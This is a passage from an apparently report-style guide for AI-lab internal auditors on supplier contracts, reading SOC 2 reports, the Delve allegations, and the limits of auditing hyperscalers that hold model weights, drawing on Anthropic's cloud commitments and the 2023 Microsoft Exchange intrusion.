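| Most the lab could recover | $5 million | $5 million |

The storage cap would cover about 4% of the loss. Although the chip cap is more than four times the loss, the lab still recovers at most $5 million, because the exclusion for lost profits applies whatever the cap is. Negotiating a higher cap would therefore gain the lab nothing here unless it first got the exclusion changed.

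The lab could struggle to recover even the $5 million. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, but doesn't warrant that the content will be secure. The lab would have to prove that AWS broke that promise and that the investigation costs aren't an indirect loss, which the agreement also excludes.

An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses, usually from claims by outsiders. It can be worth more than ordinary liability because AWS exempts its indemnity payments from its cap on liability. However, AWS's indemnity covers claims that its services infringe somebody's intellectual property, not theft of the customer's secrets. The customer gives AWS a wider indemnity, which covers outsiders' claims arising from the customer's use of the services. Indemnities are more useful against data licensors.

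OpenAI's terms for its own suppliers are more generous, but the costs they cover are typical of a personal data leak. A supplier whose breach of the terms causes an incident must reimburse OpenAI for legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring, up to the liability limits in the contract. If the supplier leaks instructions that reveal what OpenAI wants its next model to do, there may be nobody to notify and hardly any such costs to reimburse. A small annotation contractor can also pay only what it has, so unlimited liability from a firm with $30 million in assets and insurance is worth at most $30 million.

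### Testing whether a clause works

For each important clause, the auditor looks for a record that would exist only if someone had carried it out. To check the one-day rule on credentials, the auditor can ask an annotation contractor for a list of workers who have left and compare their departure dates with the dates their accounts were closed. To check screening, the auditor can pick workers from the lab's login records, as in the search for unlisted suppliers, and confirm that the contractor screened each of them before their first login.

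The auditor then asks when the lab last used its right to audit, and asks to see the report. If the lab has never used it, the auditor can report only that the supplier agreed to it. The first attempt to use the right often exposes disagreements over the wording, such as which records are "relevant". Since OpenAI's right lasts for a year after a contract ends, its auditors could choose a supplier whose contract ended eight months ago and check whether it deleted the data.

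OpenAI has advertised for someone to examine the configurations and logs of its suppliers, including cloud and chip suppliers, "moving beyond questionnaires and attestations". Configurations and logs are the right kind of evidence to seek, but hiring someone to examine them doesn't give OpenAI access to a hyperscaler's logs.

A lab can test a breach-notice term with an inexpensive drill. Suppose it asks a contractor at 18:00 on a Friday to respond as if a worker's laptop with a live login had just gone missing. The contractor's email reaches the lab's security mailbox at 11:00 on Sunday, 41 hours later and within the 48-hour deadline. Nobody at the lab reads it until 9:00 on Monday. The contractor has passed, but a thief would have had the login for 63 hours, and the drill's finding is against the lab for not reading the email sooner. The delay would probably be longer in a real incident,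 because the contractor would first have to discover the loss.

### Why the clauses are still worth having

The best argument for these clauses is that most of their value comes before any lawsuit. A supplier that has to pass a review before it can start work has a reason to fix its access controls now. Microsoft's *SSPA* page, for example, states that new suppliers in the programme can't begin work until they have completed the compliance cycle. A damages clause gives a much weaker incentive, since the supplier may reasonably expect that nobody will trace a leak back to it.

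Without a clause that requires it, a contractor has no contractual duty to give an auditor its logs. OpenAI's terms require suppliers to provide audit logs on request, so a refusal is a breach that the auditor can report. Clauses can also give a developer grounds to leave a supplier. Google may immediately suspend a supplier's access to its protected information if it reasonably decides that the supplier isn't complying, without first proving any loss. For a contractor that earns much of its income from one lab, the threat of suspension probably matters more than the capped damages.

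Confidentiality terms can also help a developer against people who never signed them. US trade secret law protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and contracts that bind suppliers and their subcontractors are common evidence of such measures. If training methods leak to a competitor, the developer may be able to ask a court to stop the competitor from using them. This works only if the developer finds out and acts before the methods have spread too far for a court order to help.

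These terms work best against suppliers that need the lab's business. For example, a lab gains little from the right to leave a hyperscaler if it has nowhere else to run its models.

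## What does a supplier's SOC report prove?

A lab that can't inspect a hyperscaler must rely largely on reports by the hyperscaler's accountants. Smaller suppliers provide the same kind of report, often hoping to avoid an inspection. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the standards for these reports, and only a licensed accounting firm can sign one. Supplier-risk teams often file them as proof that a supplier is secure, a conclusion that goes well beyond the accountants' opinion.

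### Three reports and two types

| Report | Subject | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect customers' financial reporting | The supplier's managers, its customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Security, plus any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Customers and others who know enough about the system |
| SOC 3 | The same subjects as SOC 2, without the detailed tests and results | Anyone |

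A lab's financial auditors want SOC 1 reports from suppliers such as payroll processors. KPMG's *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits* explains that these reports often replace the testing that financial auditors used to do on accounting systems in a client's own offices. SOC 1 reports contain little about whether a cloud company's engineers can copy model weights, so they are the wrong document for a supplier to send in response to a security question.

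SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountants assess whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose an annotation platform promises to close a departing worker's account within one business day. For a Type 1 report, the accountants might read the procedure and check that the system can close accounts. For a Type 2 report, they would check whether the platform closed accounts in time for a sample of the workers who left during the year. SOC 3 reports are always Type 2, according to Infosec Institute's *SOC 2 compliance*, but they don't show which tests failed.

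Many suppliers advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant". Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Accountants also never use the word "compliance" in these examinations. A supplier could use either phrase after a Type 1 report, or after a Type 2 report in which the accountants found serious problems, so the lab has to ask for the report itself.

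### Who pays, and who draws the boundary

The supplier commissions the report, chooses the accounting firm and pays it. Customers of software companies and data centres often ask for a report before they will buy (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*), so the supplier usually wants a clean one quickly. The supplier also chooses which products and sites to include, which of the four optional subjects to add, how long the period lasts and whether to leave out its own suppliers. The accounting firm must be independent and can refuse a misleading scope, but it doesn't work for the lab and has no duty to test what the lab worries about.

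A supplier has an obvious conflict of interest when it chooses and pays its own auditor, although companies do the same for audits of their accounts. Having every customer inspect the supplier instead would be hard to run. If a cloud company had 3,000 customers and each sent inspectors for one day a year, about 12 teams would be in its buildings every working day. The inspectors would be a security risk, and most of them would ask for the same records. A single accounting firm can also examine records that a large cloud company would never show to a customer that competes with it.

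A Type 2 report is also much better evidence than a questionnaire. An outside auditor has looked at dated records from different parts of the year, and a supplier can't easily create nine months of access reviews the week before a visit. For most of a lab's suppliers, a good Type 2 report is probably enough.

### Reading a Type 2 report

The accountants give an opinion on whether the supplier described its system fairly, whether the controls were suitably designed, and whether they worked throughout the period. For the last two, the accountants use AICPA's criteria to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the supplier met its own commitments to customers. An unqualified opinion is a pass, a qualified opinion is a pass except for a stated problem, an adverse opinion is a fail, and a disclaimer means the accountants couldn't get enough evidence to decide. Accountants can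 give an unqualified opinion even when some tests failed, if they judge that the supplier still met the criteria, so the reader needs to read beyond the opinion.

The lab should next check which systems the report covers. The supplier's managers write the system description, and the lab should compare it with the supplier's invoices. A cloud company's report might cover its storage service and ordinary servers but not a newly opened cluster of AI chips. An annotation platform's report might cover its website but not the offices where its annotators work. The AICPA is consulting on changes to the criteria for these descriptions, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

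The period a report covers also matters, because the auditor's opinion doesn't cover anything after that period ends. A supplier's first Type 2 report may cover only three months, which is too short to show whether the supplier repeats a quarterly review.

The reader then checks which subjects the supplier chose. A lab worried about outages needs the report to cover availability, and one worried about leaked task instructions needs it to cover confidentiality. Processing integrity mostly concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, not whether the labels are true. A platform could pass if it recorded every label exactly as the worker entered it, even if the worker had guessed.

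Most of the evidence is in a table that lists each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. The weakest test is inquiry, which means asking the supplier's staff whether they carry out the control. Inspecting records or repeating the control provides much stronger evidence. Rushed examinations may rely too heavily on inquiry, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, so a table that consists mostly of inquiries is a reason for caution.

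Failed tests appear in the table as exceptions. Suppose the accountants checked 25 departing workers and found that two kept their accounts for 9 and 31 days after leaving. The lab should ask whether either of them worked on its projects and whether anyone used the accounts during that time. The supplier often adds a reply to each exception, such as "management has since automated this process". The accountants usually haven't tested that reply, so the lab needs evidence of the fix.

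Controls may have failed even if the table lists no exceptions. Suppose the supplier's managers skipped one of 12 monthly access reviews, and the accountants checked three months at random. They would miss the skipped review 75% of the time. If the supplier closed 5% of accounts late, a random sample of 25 would contain no late ones about 28% of the time. Samples this small can reveal a control that often fails, but they are a poor way to find the single lapse that may be all an attacker needs.

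The report also names the supplier's own suppliers, called subservice organisations. Under the inclusive method, the accountants test those companies' relevant controls too. Under the more common carve-out method, they exclude those controls and list the ones they assume each company has. A carve-out is a legitimate way to avoid retesting a large cloud company for each of its customers, but the lab has to get evidence about the excluded controls from elsewhere.

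### The controls left to the developer

The last part to read is the list of complementary user entity controls, which the supplier assumes its customers operate. The accountants don't test these controls. If the lab doesn't operate them, the supplier's own controls may not be enough to protect it, even if the accountants gave an unqualified opinion.

Each assumption therefore needs a matching control at the lab, with a named owner. The table below does this for a typical annotation platform.

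| The report assumes that the customer... | Control at the lab | Internal audit's test |
|---|---|---|
| removes its own staff from the platform when they leave | The identity team closes the account within one business day | Compare the lab's list of leavers with the platform's list of active accounts |
| sets up secure login | Staff can log in only through the lab's single sign-on, with a second factor | Try to log in with a password alone |
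| limits what it uploads | A research manager approves any task that contains output from an unreleased model | Pick ten recent tasks and look for the approval |
| reviews who has administrator rights | The project's owner reviews the list every quarter | Look for accounts that the review led someone to remove |
| checks the work it receives | The data team re-grades a random sample of labels before training | Find a batch that failed and see whether the team kept it out of training |

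Suppose no one at the lab is responsible for the first control. A researcher who leaves for a competitor could then still open the lab's projects on the platform for months. The platform did everything it had promised, so its report would show no exception, and the finding would be against the lab.

Some of a report's assumptions won't apply to the lab. If the report assumes that customers protect the keys to an automated connection and the lab has no such connection, the supplier-risk team only needs to record that. The report informs the customer's assessment but "does not relieve the user entity of responsibility for risk", according to *3 face of SOC* in the Journal of Accountancy.

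### An annotation platform with a three-month gap

Suppose a lab's internal auditor is reviewing 2026 and needs assurance up to 31 December. The lab's annotation platform has sent a SOC 2 Type 2 report with an unqualified opinion, covering 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The platform stores the lab's instructions and samples of model output with a cloud host, whose controls the report excludes ("carves out").

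The report covers January to September. For the rest of the year, the platform offers a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, in which its managers state that they know of no significant changes to the controls since 30 September. The accountants haven't tested anything in the letter and don't sign it. If the platform moved to a new login system on 20 October and a mistake left old accounts open, managers who hadn't noticed the mistake could honestly write that the controls still work.

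The letter is still useful because it puts a named manager on record, and a supplier's refusal to write one may indicate a problem. But the letter is the same kind of evidence as a completed questionnaire, so the auditor should not record October to December as tested.

The carve-out needs a separate document, the cloud host's own SOC 2 Type 2 report, covering the services and locations that the platform uses. In this example, the host's latest report runs from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. When the auditor does the work in January 2027, the evidence looks like this:

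| Part of 2026 | The platform's controls | The host's controls |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Within a Type 2 report | Within a Type 2 report |
| April to September | Within a Type 2 report | No report yet |
| October to December | Bridge letter only | No report yet |

The lab has two unqualified opinions, but the periods they cover overlap for only three months of the year it cares about. A host that issues reports every six months would leave a smaller gap.

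The auditor also has to check the platform's report against the host's. The host's report has its own list of controls that it leaves to customers, and here the customer is the platform. For example, the host might assume that customers decide who can open their storage folders, so the auditor should look for a test of those permissions in the platform's report. If there isn't one, both companies could have clean reports while a folder containing the lab's instructions is open to anyone on the internet.

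The lab may not be able to get the host's report directly, because only certain readers may see it. If the lab is also a customer of the host, it can request the report. Otherwise, it can read the host's SOC 3 report, if one exists, and ask the platform for evidence that someone there read the restricted report and followed up on the exceptions.

The platform's next report will cover October to December 2026, but its period doesn't end until 30 September 2027. Even then, if the accountants pick three of the period's 12 monthly access reviews at random, there is a 38% chance that none comes from those three months. The auditor would do better to ask the platform now for its October to December records of departing workers and closed accounts. The auditor doesn't need a bridge letter for the lab's own controls, which it can test up to 31 December.

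### A clean opinion and a stolen model

The AICPA's criteria set broad objectives, such as restricting access to authorised people, and the supplier chooses controls to meet them. The criteria come with "points of focus", which describe features a control might have. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that suppliers don't have to address every one. The supplier and its accountants judge whether the controls meet the criteria overall.

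Two suppliers can therefore meet the same criterion with very different protection. One might promise that "management periodically reviews access", and the other that the head of infrastructure compares every administrator account with the staff list each month and removes any mismatch within a day. The first supplier is less likely to have an exception, because almost any review would satisfy its control. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) warns that controls written this broadly may be easy to pass but give little assurance. A report that lists two exceptions to demanding controls may therefore be more reassuring than one that lists none because the controls were vague.

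The problem is worse for model weights, because the criteria don't specify which attackers a supplier has to stop. A GPU cloud might screen its staff, review access every quarter and log administrators' actions. A foreign intelligence agency could still recruit an engineer who has a good reason to work on the machines and who copies a lab's weights during a routine repair. The screening, reviews and logs would all have worked as the report describes, and the accountants could properly give an unqualified opinion for that year. An unqualified opinion doesn't correspond to any of RAND's security levels, so a lab that wants protection against state agencies has to specify and test that protection separately.

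AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that their points of focus would cover AI governance, the management of training data, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (planting misleading material in training data). It does not list theft of model weights among the AI topics. *SOC 2 updates*, published by Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the draft would also put suppliers' management of their own suppliers in a separate section and expand the criteria on system changes from one to three.

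These changes would give a lab better questions to ask annotation contractors and data licensors, but the supplier would still choose its own controls. AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. A supplier that waited until then and reported on a full year might not have a report under the new criteria until early 2029, although AICPA would allow earlier use.

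### How reliable are the accountants?

A SOC report's value also depends on whether the accountants did the tests. In recent years, dozens of software companies have begun selling tools that collect evidence for SOC examinations, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most can't sign a report because they aren't accounting firms, so some refer customers to a network of small firms that can. The tools save time because accountants can pull records straight from a supplier's systems instead of sorting through screenshots. But a firm that depends on a software company for clients has a reason not to slow the examination down. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that contracts limiting the accountants' control over scope, timing or evidence can threaten their independence.

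Some of the accountants making this complaint work for established firms that charge more, so they have a commercial interest in it. Part of their argument still holds, because an auditor can't observe six months of operation in three weeks. A supplier that already has months of good records might get a Type 2 report quickly, but a startup that wrote its first access policy in May can't have a meaningful six-month report in June.

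Little independent research appears to exist on how often SOC 2 reports miss failing controls, and it would be hard to do because most reports are confidential. The accounting profession checks its own work through peer review, in which one firm's accountants examine a sample of another firm's work, normally every three years. In May 2026, AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file often isn't enough to find template work. If there are warning signs, such as unreasonable timelines, the reviewer may select several examinations, often about five, and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients mean that the firm didn't follow professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the number of hours spent on SOC 2 examinations as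 a risk factor.

The tougher checks show that AICPA takes the problem seriously, but the *Journal of Accountancy* article on them gives no failure rate for SOC 2 reports, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. A lab can still look up an individual accounting firm's peer review status in AICPA's public database (Plante Moran, *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters*, 2026). If the firm isn't enrolled in peer review, that is a reason to reject its report, but a pass shows only that reviewers were satisfied with the files they chose.

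### The Delve allegations

Delve is a startup that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In *Delve*, published in March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of selling fake compliance. The first-hand part of the account describes a product with almost no tailoring, in which customers clicked "save" to adopt documents that Delve had already filled in.

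The more serious allegations rest on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports allegedly found that 493 used the same template. It also allegedly found finished conclusions and test results in reports for clients that hadn't yet supplied a description of their company or any evidence. Some reports allegedly contained conclusions written before the observation period had ended, and some allegedly marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews or logging.

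Delve denies the claims. It says it doesn't issue reports and independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). It also says the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

The shared wording in 493 of the 494 leaked reports is less damning than it looks. Accountants use set wording for much of a SOC 2 report, so honest reports from one firm share a lot of text. The leaked files were also drafts, which the accountants might have corrected before signing. But a template can't explain a test result that someone wrote before receiving the evidence. If that allegation is true, it matters far more than the shared wording, and the accountants who signed such reports would be as much to blame as Delve.

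AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance company, which it doesn't name. It has announced no finding. It says it will act against members if it finds that they broke professional standards, skipped peer review or had no licence, and that it can refer cases to the state boards that license accountants. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, the Delve customers Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms, and Delve left the startup accelerator Y Combinator. These departures show a loss of confidence but don't prove the allegations.

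The affair matters most for a lab's smaller suppliers, such as new annotation platforms and makers of software tools. With a hyperscaler, the bigger worry is usually what its report leaves out. If a lab finds that a supplier's report came through Delve, it should treat the supplier as having no report until the facts are clearer. It shouldn't assume that the supplier's controls are bad, since the supplier may have run them properly and received a poor examination. For a top-tier supplier, the lab should test the important controls directly or ask for a new examination by a firm it has checked.

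The same caution applies to cheap reports from anyone else. In *Boardroom*, an article in the IIA's magazine, Kelly (2026) urges boards to question firms that sell easy assurance. A lab with hundreds of suppliers probably has several reports signed by the same small firm, so its auditor can also use the peer reviewers' method and compare five of them, skipping the standard wording. The reports on an annotation contractor with 10,000 home workers and a software company with 12 employees should not list the same risks, controls and sample sizes. If they do, the auditor should ask both suppliers what the accountants examined, and retest one control at each.

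## How far can a developer audit a cloud provider it cannot do without?

Anthropic would find it very hard to leave the three hyperscalers that supply it. In a prospectus amended on 2 November 2026, it disclosed that it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, whose AI business develops the rival Grok models. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how each agreement can end, and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares each commitment's average yearly value with the supplier's revenue.

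| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can leave | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it | 4.1% (of parent company Alphabet's) |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | The same for Microsoft, plus a right to cancel capacity it hasn't delivered | 2.1% |
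| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either company, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 | 63% |

A serious security failure is therefore one of the few things that could release Anthropic from its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but only if it breaks a term of the contract. If an audit found that too many of a provider's engineers could access the model weights, the provider could fix the problem and keep the contract, or deny that there was a breach if the contract promised only "reasonable" security. Either way, the developer would still owe the minimum.

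### How much has Anthropic committed?

Press reports give very different totals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, and the total at up to $750 billion. The larger figure had already appeared in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which broke down a draft of the prospectus. Forlini has a range in between, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, takes a higher total from the amended filing. They count different things:

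| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing from Anthropic's main partners |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's AI chips from 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and leases of chips; the draft figure also included up to $150 billion of deals under negotiation |
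| $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind, including $213.8 billion that depends on conditions or that a party can cancel |

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the prospectus's measures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The $276.2 billion is a better measure of dependence than any of the totals, because Anthropic can't reduce it by using less.

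OpenAI probably depends on its providers to a similar degree, but it has no public filing of its own. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts at face value, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Its figure for Amazon implies about $138 billion more. Most of these contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI could avoid paying.

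Outsiders also can't tell what either company may inspect. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a chip lease, two office leases and several financing agreements among them, but no cloud service contract. Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but a listing won't necessarily make its audit clauses public.

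### What the providers learn

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information, so its staff saw terms that are normally secret. Their evidence ends in September 2024, before the contracts in the first table.

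The staff found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received from their cloud partners on those partners' own services. They warned that the partnerships could make it more expensive for a developer to switch clouds, for contractual and technical reasons. A developer that has promised its budget to one cloud has less to spend at another, and software tuned for Amazon's chips needs more work before it runs well on Nvidia's. The staff also warned that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors can't get.

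Some of this is out of date. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft ended Microsoft's right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI now buys from several of Microsoft's competitors. But the FTC's concern about information still seems to apply, since Anthropic has more recently warned investors that its suppliers may gain insight into its operations.

The staff were studying competition, and whether a developer can inspect its provider wasn't one of their main concerns, so the study doesn't show that developers have no right to do so. It does support the narrower point that the partnerships could pass information from the developer to the provider. A provider also learns things from running its machines, such as how many chips a developer is using and when a large job starts. The developer doesn't learn about the provider's controls in a similar way and has to ask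 for that information.

An internal auditor can ask the provider which employees can see the lab's usage figures and whether any of them work on the provider's own AI models. The provider should be able to supply a list of the roles with access and a rule that keeps the two groups apart. The auditor probably can't verify the list, but a provider without such a rule will find the question hard to answer.

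### The layers a customer can't see

A lab that rents machines can inspect its own side of the service, including its accounts, network settings, encryption and logs. The cloud company controls the layers beneath.

| Layer | How an attacker could use it | What the customer usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Remove a drive or attach a device to a server | Accountants' tests of door records and visitor logs |
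| Firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip or server | Install an altered version that copies data from memory | Statements from the chip maker or provider, sometimes with signed evidence from the hardware |
| The software that separates customers | Exploit a flaw to read another customer's memory | Descriptions of the design, and notice of a flaw once the provider has fixed it |
| The provider's staff and their tools | Recruit an engineer who has repair access | Accountants' tests of a sample of access reviews, and sometimes logs of staff access |

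Some providers give customers a limited view of what the provider's own staff do with their data. Google sells Access Transparency, which records when its staff access a customer's content, and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or refuse some requests by its engineers to access the customer's data. An auditor should check that the lab has turned on such features for every account that holds weights, and that someone reads the results. But these logs come from the provider's own systems, and they wouldn't reveal an engineer who had bypassed the tool that writes them.

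The auditor should record who tested each layer, when, and how, rather than calling it "secure". A fair entry would be "Amazon's accountants sampled access reviews at this site". For some layers, the entry will have to be "nobody outside the provider". The board can't decide what to do about an untested layer unless the report identifies it.

### When the cloud company runs the model itself

Cloud companies also sell access to other companies' models. AWS does this through Amazon Bedrock, whose models include Anthropic's Claude. The developer hands its model over to AWS, which runs it for its own customers.

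According to AWS's documentation, AWS keeps a separate "model deployment account" for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into them. The developer has no access to the accounts, to Bedrock's logs, or to customers' prompts and the model's answers.

This design keeps developers' models apart from one another, and it lets a customer such as a bank use Claude through Bedrock without Anthropic being able to read its questions. But it also stops Anthropic from seeing who accesses the account that holds its model. A lab that rents machines can at least log what happens in the software it installs, whereas in Bedrock it depends on AWS to notice and report any copying of the weights.

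The arrangement also puts the model in more places. If AWS runs a model in 12 regions, there should be at least 12 deployment accounts to protect. The EU's code of practice calls for a register of storage locations, and that register should list all of these accounts.

The auditor can still test the handover. The lab's release team should have a record of every version it delivered, with the date, the person who approved it and a digital fingerprint of the files. The auditor can compare that record with the versions AWS offers to find any that AWS has withdrawn. If AWS has withdrawn two versions from those 12 regions, the lab needs confirmation of 24 deletions. A missing confirmation doesn't mean AWS kept the files, but the lab should ask about it.

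The main unknown is how many people on the Bedrock team could copy a model, and what would stop them. Without revealing anything about its customers, AWS could say how many people have that access, whether one of them can act alone, and when the alarm for large transfers was last tested. A developer that sells through Bedrock should ask for this information before it delivers its next model, because it can still withhold that model.

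### What Microsoft's customers could not see

Cloud failures rarely become public in enough detail to show whether a customer could have found the weakness. An exception is an attack in May and June 2023, when hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024.

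The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft used to mark login tokens as genuine. Anyone who held it could forge a token and enter an account without a password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. The company used to replace such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, so the 2016 key still worked. A separate flaw let tokens signed with the consumer key open government and company accounts.

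Customers couldn't see the old key or the flaw, and they could see some traces of the intrusion only if they had paid for detailed mailbox logs. The State Department discovered the attack because its premium licence included these logs and its staff had written an alert for unusual access. It then told Microsoft. Victims with cheaper licences didn't have the logs.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and acknowledged to the board by November that this was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until March 2024. An auditor who used the published explanation as evidence between November and March would have relied on an account that Microsoft knew was inaccurate.

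The case shows that a big provider with all the usual independent reports could leave a basic control switched off for two years without its customers knowing. It doesn't show that every hyperscaler has a similar weakness, since the board found that some other cloud companies protected such keys better than Microsoft did. The signing key was part of the login system, which sits across all four layers in the table above and isn't listed as one of them, so an auditor could easily forget to ask about it.

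Microsoft has since made the detailed logs available to customers with standard licences. It also reports that it has moved the consumer signing service to hardware-protected machines and now replaces the keys automatically. These changes address the weaknesses in this case, but customers mostly have to trust Microsoft's account of the changes to the signing service. Outside scrutiny has weakened, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

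Auditors can learn more from a precise question than from a site visit. A customer could have asked Microsoft when it last replaced its signing keys and whether it did so automatically. An honest answer would have exposed the old key, which nobody could have found by walking through a data centre. A refusal would have given the customer a concern to raise with its board.

### Four obstacles to an inspection

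#### The provider may refuse

AWS tells customers that it doesn't offer tours of its data centres because they hold many customers' data. In their published terms, the big cloud companies generally offer reports instead of inspections. But refusing inspections is a commercial policy, and providers have made exceptions for banks, whose regulators insist on access. A lab has no such regulator, so it has to negotiate access before it signs the contract.

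If the provider still refuses, the auditor should ask for the refusal in writing, with reasons. A provider that won't let anyone into a building may still allow checks that are weaker than an inspection but better than a certificate. It might let its internal auditors discuss their findings with the lab, or show a sample of access records on a screen without handing over copies.

#### Inspections cost money

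If ten specialists each spent 12 weeks examining one provider, working 40 hours a week at $400 an hour, the inspection would cost $1.92 million. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, so the inspection would cost less than 0.02% of that. Price is therefore not a serious reason for a large lab to skip it.

A better objection is that an audit takes up the provider's staff time. Its engineers have to explain the systems, collect records and escort visitors, and the few people who understand the firmware of a new AI chip are busy. The lab can offer to pay for their time, but there would still be few of them. The lab can reduce the burden by limiting the inspection to questions that the SOC reports leave open, such as who can install firmware on the machines that hold model weights.

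#### Other customers need protection too

A hyperscaler has good reason not to show its defences to every large customer. Details of guard routes or of the software that separates customers would help an attacker, and a customer's inspectors might see other companies' information. If the customer is an AI lab, its inspectors would also be working for a competitor.

The argument is weaker for equipment that only one lab uses. AWS built a very large cluster of its own chips, Project Rainier, for Anthropic. Inspecting its halls and access records should expose little about anyone else. The argument still partly applies to the management software, which may be the same as in the rest of AWS. AWS and Anthropic could choose an independent firm to examine that software on AWS's premises and give Anthropic only its conclusions. Several customers could also share one inspection, which would reduce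 the number of visitors.

#### The developer may not want to act

An inspection can reveal a serious weakness that a lab can't afford to respond to. For example, a lab that owes a provider $11 billion a year might move a year's work elsewhere and pay 50% more because it has to buy at short notice. The replacement would cost $16.5 billion. Unless the lab could make up the missed spending later in the contract, it would still owe the first provider $11 billion, bringing its bill for the year to $27.5 billion.

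The 50% figure is invented, but short-term computing does cost more. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that this cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A developer may also find no spare capacity to buy. Anthropic has said that its customers consistently want more computing than it has.

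The suppliers' investments add to the pressure. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in further financing, released in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, according to Zinner. If Anthropic refused new capacity from Amazon until Amazon fixed a weakness, it might have to wait for that money too. Amazon and Google can't vote against an audit, since their shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, but Anthropic's managers can still see that a dispute could hold up financing.

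Internal auditors can stop this conflict from changing the finding, even though they can't remove it. They should rate the severity of the weakness before anyone works out the cost of leaving the provider, and report the two to the board separately. Otherwise a "critical" finding can become "moderate" because nobody has a practical way to fix it.

The lab can also respond without leaving. It could keep its unreleased models away from the weaker provider and use that provider only for older models. It could limit which of the provider's staff may work on its machines, or pay for a separate network. If the lab decides to accept the risk, its board should set a date to review that risk, preferably before the next large purchase.

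### What can a very large customer demand?

Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon makes up about 19% of AWS's backlog, the work that customers have ordered and not yet received. AWS's managers would therefore notice if Anthropic were unhappy. Measured against total revenue, Anthropic is a small customer of the hyperscalers. Its commitment to Amazon is worth 1.5% of Amazon's revenue a year, but most of that revenue has nothing to do with computing.

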